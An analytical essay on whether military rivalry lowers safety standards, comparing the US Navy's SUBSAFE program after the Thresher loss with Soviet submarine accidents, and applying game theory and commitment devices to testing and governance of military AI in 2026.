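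Haste is a plausible explanation for the accidents on the early Soviet submarines. The historian Taylor Downing says the Soviets built K-19 too quickly because they were trying to catch up with the United States, according to InsideHook's *The USSR's First Nuclear Submarine Was Actually A Disaster*. Designers of the class that included K-8 sacrificed safety for performance, according to The National Interest's *Russia's First Nuclear Attack Submarine Was a Real Killer* (2017). There is less evidence that haste caused the later accidents. The trouble on K-219, for instance, began with a seal on a missile hatch, according to an account from the National Security Archive, and the seal could have failed from wear or poor maintenance even without pressure from a rival.

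Soviet writers made the same accusation against the Americans. In 1964 a reviewer in the military newspaper *Red Star* wrote that the US Navy had tested the *Thresher* with "criminal haste".

Two of the five accidents in the table were reactor failures, and the other three involved fires. SUBSAFE covers neither, so a Soviet copy of the program would probably have saved few of the men who died. For reactors, the more relevant comparison is with the separate organization under Admiral Hyman Rickover that built the US Navy's reactors. Ølgaard knew of no Western nuclear ship that had suffered a loss-of-coolant accident like K-19's.

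### Why did the two navies respond differently?

The simplest explanation, that the US Navy was protecting its own people, is incomplete. The US bore almost all the harm from the *Thresher* disaster, which killed American sailors and shipyard workers and destroyed one of the Navy's most advanced weapons. Bearing that harm may have been necessary for reform, but Soviet accidents also killed Soviet crews, so it can't explain why the two navies responded differently.

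Public attention seems to have mattered more. Congress held hearings on the *Thresher* and made the Navy admit to poor quality control. The loss of the *Scorpion* five years later killed nearly as many people, but the country was preoccupied with Vietnam and the assassinations of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy, and Congress held no similar investigation. According to Bradley, the Navy quietly dropped the shorter overhauls, but it didn't start another program like SUBSAFE.

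The Soviet public had little chance to demand safer submarines. Even in 1986, the Soviet press gave only brief accounts of the loss of the submarine K-219, as it usually did with disasters, according to EBSCO. The US Navy was secretive too, and started releasing the main *Thresher* records in 2020 only because a lawsuit forced it to. But Americans knew at once that the *Thresher* had sunk, and members of Congress could question the admirals.

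After a silver-sealed joint failed on the *Thresher* in 1961, Rickover had the joints in the reactor compartment replaced with welded ones, while the rest of the submarine kept its old joints. He persuaded the congressional committee that his quality control should be the model for the whole submarine, which gave its members a stricter standard to demand.

A powerful safety office can raise standards elsewhere while resisting scrutiny of its own work. Rickover's independence allowed him to protect his organization in this way. When the *Thresher*'s reactor shut down, procedure required cutting off the steam that might have driven the submarine upward for a few more minutes. Callaghan's interviews suggest that Rickover persuaded the inquiry not to make recommendations about reactors, although his organization later changed the procedure.

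The United States also risked less by waiting, because it had nuclear submarines several years before the Soviet Union and American naval leaders believed their technology was superior, even though the Soviets had more boats. This fits the race models, in which the leader is careful and the laggard takes risks, and it explains K-19 fairly well. But the American lead didn't prevent the shortcuts on the *Thresher* or the delays to the *Scorpion*'s safety work.

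### How good a counterexample is it?

SUBSAFE is a counterexample to the claim that military rivalry always lowers safety standards. The US Navy didn't cut its standards in response to Soviet haste, whereas the race-to-the-bottom argument predicts that rivals will lower their standards in response to each other.

The argument's main claim is harder to refute with this case, because the claim compares a state's testing with what the same state would do without a rival. American standards rose after 1963, but the decision to postpone the *Scorpion*'s safety work suggests they might have risen earlier or further if the Navy hadn't needed so many submarines at sea. SUBSAFE therefore shows that other forces can outweigh strong competitive pressure.

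The Navy may also have spent too much on safety. Callaghan points out that stricter standards made each submarine more expensive, so the Navy could afford fewer of them, which it might have regretted in a long war. He adds that a warship exists to destroy the enemy, so safety has military value only as far as it helps the crew do that. The US and Soviet navies never fought each other, so nobody knows whether the larger fleet or the more reliable one would have won. In peacetime, at least, the United States kept its stricter standards without losing the rivalry.

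### Which of these conditions does military AI share?

Some military AI failures, such as a fault in software that steers a crewed aircraft, would harm the state's own forces. But a targeting aid that marks a school as a military base mainly harms foreign civilians, who have no power to order congressional hearings.

AI failures are also harder to recognize than submarine losses. The navy can't treat the disappearance of a submarine with everyone aboard as routine, but when AI helps select a wrong target, the result can look like an ordinary mistake of war, as the dispute over AI's part in the Minab strike illustrates.

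A program like SUBSAFE would also be harder to apply to military AI for technical reasons. Engineers know what makes a weld strong, and a good record of a weld can remain useful for decades, but a record of a learned model's tests may be out of date after the next retraining. The Navy does apply SUBSAFE to the computerized steering on newer submarines, so such a program can cover software. For military AI, it would probably work best for checking narrow properties of the system around the model, such as whether operators can always shut a drone down or whether a separate device stops it from firing outside a set area.

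The United States still believes it is ahead, as it did in 1963, but it has been weakening its independent testing office and removing test reports from public view. The Navy did roughly the opposite, but only after 129 people died aboard the *Thresher*.

An equivalent of the depth limit would be much easier to introduce than the rest of SUBSAFE. An army could let analysts use a new targeting aid to decide which images to examine first, but not to pass targets to the artillery until testers had approved it for that use. Commanders who wanted faster targeting would then have a reason to push for the tests.

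## Can one state's safety standards slow the race?

The US Navy made its own submarines safer after 1963, but Soviet submarines went on having serious accidents. Two small games show when one state's care would give its rival a reason to be careful too. In both, each state either tests with care or rushes, and its payoff depends on what the other does:

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
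| State is careful | 4 | 1 |
| State rushes | 3 in the first game, 5 in the second | 2 |

The first game is Jervis's Stag Hunt and the second is his Prisoner's Dilemma, with numerical payoffs added. Suppose one state promises to be careful and its rival believes it. In the Stag Hunt, the rival gets 4 for being careful and 3 for rushing, so it does best by being careful. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it gets 5 for rushing, so it rushes. The state that kept its promise then gets 1, when it could have had 2 by rushing as well.

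In the first game, the rival doesn't have to be certain. If it thinks the state will be careful with probability p, care is at least as good as rushing when

4p + (1 − p) ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p),

or when p is at least one half. A promise that raises the rival's estimate from 40 to 60 percent is therefore enough to change its choice. As the temptation grows, the promise has to be more convincing. If rushing against a careful rival pays 3.5, p must be at least two thirds, and if it pays 4, only certainty will do.

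A conditional promise can work even in the second game if the states play it repeatedly. Suppose each state is careful until it sees the other rush, and then rushes in every later round. A state that rushes first gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later round, so it does at least as well by staying careful if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. If the other state takes two rounds to notice, that chance has to be at least 58 percent. Shortcuts in testing are hard for a rival to see, so a conditional promise about testing is weaker than one about warships.

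### Which game is military AI?

The answer differs between systems, and even between tests of the same system. Missile-warning software fits the first game, because a false alarm on either side would endanger both and a state gains little by fielding its software early. Armed drones that patrol near a rival's ships are similar, because a malfunction could set off a clash that neither government wants.

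A technology that both governments expect to settle their whole rivalry is more likely to belong in the second game.

The targeting aid doesn't fit either game neatly. Testing it against decoys makes it a better weapon, so an army has a reason to do so whatever its rival does. Checks that stop it from marking schools as targets take time and mostly protect foreign civilians, who are not players in the game. An army inclined to skip those checks is unlikely to change its mind because a rival runs them. One state's promise to take care can therefore do the most good when a system's failure would hurt both rivals.

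### What makes a promise binding

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who wants to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise to stay silent, but nothing would hold him to it once he was free. Schelling suggested that the prisoner could make his promise believable by giving up some of his freedom to break it. He could confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, who could then blackmail him if he talked.

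A state can do something similar with a commitment device, a step that penalizes it for abandoning a declared policy. In the second game, a state that would lose more than 1 by breaking its promise gets less than 4 for rushing against a careful rival, so it has a reason to keep it. But this changes only the state's own incentives, and its rival may still be tempted to exploit it.

Schelling's reasoning suggests judging a safety standard by whether rivals can see it and how much the state that set it would lose by reversing it. It also matters whether the standard rests on something harder to change than an official's intentions, such as a law, an independent institution or the hardware.

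A safety limit that rivals can see may also be easy to remove. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons could already operate autonomously, and only policy keeps them semi-autonomous. A rival can read that policy, but the Pentagon can change it quickly. If engineers built a drone that physically couldn't fire until a person released the weapon, the limit would be harder to remove, but a rival couldn't see the wiring that enforced it.

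### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The best-known American standard of this kind is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. It requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Breaking Defense reported that the rewrite added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version an inadequate response to the dangers.

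Anyone can read the directive, and Chinese experts follow American policy documents. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) analyzed a new White House memorandum on military AI less than three weeks after President Trump signed it. But the Pentagon would not comment on reviews of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

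The directive also covers less than its title might suggest. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The targeting aid only marks launchers for soldiers to shell, so it would probably not face the strictest reviews. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat software that finds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

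Above all, the directive is easy to reverse. A deputy secretary of defense approved the 2023 version, and Pentagon leaders can replace it without a vote in Congress. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, requires an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. Yearly reviews should help the rule keep up with the technology, but they also mean that a rival can't rely on it much beyond the next review.

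Trump's memorandum still requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and orders officials to draw up standard test methods within 120 days. It also tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. A Chinese analyst could read the memorandum as evidence that the Americans plan to be careful or that they don't.

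Trump also wrote that competitors use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". This claim is closer to race-to-the-bottom reasoning than Hegseth's January strategy, because it concerns how carefully rivals behave, not just how fast they move. But Trump gave no evidence for it, and he didn't say the US should reduce its own oversight to match.

Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version compressed testing. The 90 days ended on September 3. In late September the government still hadn't published a new version, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report from China's state news agency Xinhua.

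The same report cites a Washington Post account of UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva earlier that month. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats pushed to delete clauses that required weapons to behave predictably and reliably and required people to review AI-chosen targets before a strike. Each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Several of the deleted clauses resembled ones in the Pentagon's own directive.

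Xinhua had an obvious interest in repeating a story that embarrassed Washington, but the Post based its story on documents and three people familiar with the talks. If the story is accurate, two hostile powers worked together to weaken a standard that would have applied to both. That is odd behavior for players in the first game, who should want each other to be careful. But the text could have led to a binding treaty, and a government may follow a rule at home while refusing to let other countries hold it to that rule.

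### Which standards have held since 2025?

The law requiring an operational testing office has held up best. Only Congress can abolish the office or drop the tests that the law requires. Hegseth's stated aim of removing "non-statutory functions" suggests that the law limited what he felt able to cut. However, the law set no minimum number of staff.

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, call for systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A government can keep such principles in place and still ignore them if doing so has few consequences. The Pentagon's principles still exist, but GAO's October review showed that projects don't always follow them. The projects reviewed included weapons for recognizing targets and defeating camouflage (Eisner 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

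The United States also launched the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which dozens of countries endorsed, though not China or Russia. It calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life and the ability to switch the system off if it behaves in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding, and a government can stop following it without telling anyone.

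President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024 to govern AI in national security. In the quickest reversal, Trump rescinded it with one sentence of his June memorandum.

| Standard | What it rests on | Who can undo it | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law on operational testing | Act of Congress | Congress | Still stands, but the office is much smaller |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Pentagon leaders | Rewrite ordered, and overdue in late September 2026 |
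| 2020 ethical principles | Pentagon policy | Pentagon leaders | Still exist, but projects don't always follow them |
| 2023 Political Declaration | Nonbinding statement | Each government, for itself | Hard for outsiders to tell |
| National Security Memorandum 25 | President's signature | The president | Rescinded in June 2026 |

Five cases from one country are a small sample, and the same administration made nearly all the changes. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from Schelling's reasoning. The law remained effective where its wording applied, while standards that an official had only signed into effect could change with whoever held the office.

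Some members of Congress have drawn the same conclusion. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would put a policy on autonomous weapons into Title 10, the part of American law that governs the armed forces. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted much of the bill's language in June, with Republican support. The committee's text would write the directive's review process into law and require weapons to have fail-safes and a way for people to stop them. It would also create a record of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

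The Senate bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so it isn't meant to slow the department down. The House version left much more to the Pentagon, and as of the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would pass. Those rules would also give more work to the testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed cutting by two thirds.

Another U.S. Senate bill defines the ethical principles as those "in effect on January 1, 2025". That wording would keep the Pentagon from loosening the law's requirements by rewriting the principles.

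Congress has already passed a weaker safeguard. Its defense act for fiscal 2026 has a section on notifying Congress of waivers under the directive, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Notification makes it harder for the Pentagon to skip a review quietly, but if the Pentagon rewrites the directive so that fewer weapons need a review, it will have fewer waivers to report.

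### Signals that cost something

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre first wants states to invest in testing their own AI and in training and designs that keep people in control, which each state can do without the others' cooperation. They should then encourage others to do the same by being open about how they test and explaining why unsafe systems endanger everyone. Finally, he suggests joint declarations, codes of conduct and informal talks between experts, though he accepts that Russia and China may not take part in good faith.

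Scharre thinks costly signals, such as spending on AI safety research or test facilities, may persuade other countries better than words. But spending alone is weak evidence of honesty, because a state that plans to cheat may be willing to spend more than an honest one. Suppose a rival can't tell whether a state is in the first game or the second. If the rival doesn't trust the state, both rush and the state gets 2. If the rival does trust it, an honest state gets 4 and a state that plans to cheat gets 5. The honest state would therefore spend up to 2 to be trusted, while the cheat would spend up to 3.

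A good signal of commitment to safety has to burden a sincere state less than an insincere one. Test ranges meet this condition fairly well because they are worth much more to an army that uses them than to one that doesn't. Spending the same money on conferences about responsible AI would provide very little evidence that a state is sincere.

The political scientist James Fearon drew a related distinction in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A government can sink costs, by spending resources up front that it can't recover whatever it does later, or it can tie its hands, by making it harmful to itself to break its word. Moving troops is partly a sunk cost, while a public pledge ties a leader's hands if voters punish leaders who back down. Fearon was studying threats to fight. A promise to test software is likely to attract much less public attention, so voters are less likely to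 learn that a government has skipped the tests and punish it.

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the idea of costly signals to AI. They added two kinds of cost, those a government pays in installments and those it can later recover. Testing involves both, since the government has to keep paying the testers but gets some of the money back through better weapons. This research explains why some signals should be more convincing than others, but it doesn't include a case in which a rival tested its military AI more carefully because it had received such a signal.

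### Does care hand the rival an advantage?

Scharre notes that American defense leaders have sometimes described safety and ethics as a burden that their adversaries don't carry. In the second game they would be right, because a state that is careful while its rival rushes does worse than if it rushed too.

The history of biological weapons shows that rivals can exploit restraint. In 1969 President Nixon gave up American biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its program. But the United States had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones, so it could accept the risk that the Soviet Union would cheat.

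Scharre replies that careful testing is a strength in the long run because it produces weapons that work. The games can include this benefit. If care improves a state's own weapons by more than 1, care becomes its best choice in both games, whatever the rival does. The state then needs neither a promise nor an inspector, and its rival may copy its methods because they work.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) offers some support for this. It found that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget. GAO argues that requiring programs to use mature technologies could make rapid delivery possible. That standard would be stricter at the start of a program but save time by the end. Mature technology isn't necessarily safe, though, since an army could build a targeting aid entirely from proven parts without ever checking whether it marks schools as targets.

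A state therefore has to accept some disadvantage to prevent faults that mainly hurt other people. If a check adds an hour to each planned strike, the disadvantage may be small enough that a rival gains almost nothing from it.

AI companies face the same objection, and at least one has written it into its policy. In early 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. It now promises to delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The pledge therefore lapses when the race is close, which is when danger is greatest in the costly-safety race model. Because the pledge depends on Anthropic's lead rather than on competitors' conduct, it gives them no reason to be careful, and a competitor can end it by catching up. Anthropic did accept a loss of business around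 the same time, when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance and the Pentagon stopped using the models. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

### What governments said in autumn 2026

The United States and China have talked about AI repeatedly in 2026 but have put little about weapons in writing. In May, as the two countries discussed guardrails in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was interested because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If he is right, the US lead makes China more willing to talk, but in the race model the side that is behind is also the most tempted to break a promise of caution.

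After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

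Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In 2024, by contrast, Biden and Xi had both affirmed the same sentence, which said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that this wasn't a formal agreement either.

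On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

| Statement | Main commitment | What is written down |
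|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | A shared affirmation, not a formal agreement |
| US and China, September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | An American announcement |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | People always take part in military decisions made with AI | Nothing on this point, only Bessent's account |
| Manchester Compact | Oversight, disclosure, independent checks and beneficial use | A British proposal |

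The American and Chinese statements cover who makes the decision but not how well the software that informs it has been tested. A general can stay in control and still approve a strike on a school because the software identifies it as a military base. The compact's disclosure and independent checks are closer to what would slow a race to the bottom on safety, if countries agreed to apply them to their armed forces.

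Governments might be willing to go further than these statements but not as far as a treaty. In an essay for the Kroc Institute, Peter Quaranto, a visiting professor at the University of Notre Dame, notes that more than 120 countries support a treaty on autonomous weapons, while the United States and several other military powers oppose discussing one. He proposes that they start with voluntary safeguards, alone or in pairs, because even rivals share an interest in avoiding unintended escalation. This makes most sense for systems in the first game, where each side benefits when the other is careful.

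A country that adopts such safeguards alone can still bind itself to them by law. Britain hasn't yet done so for AI in general. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. He is therefore asking other governments to commit themselves before Parliament has bound his own government.
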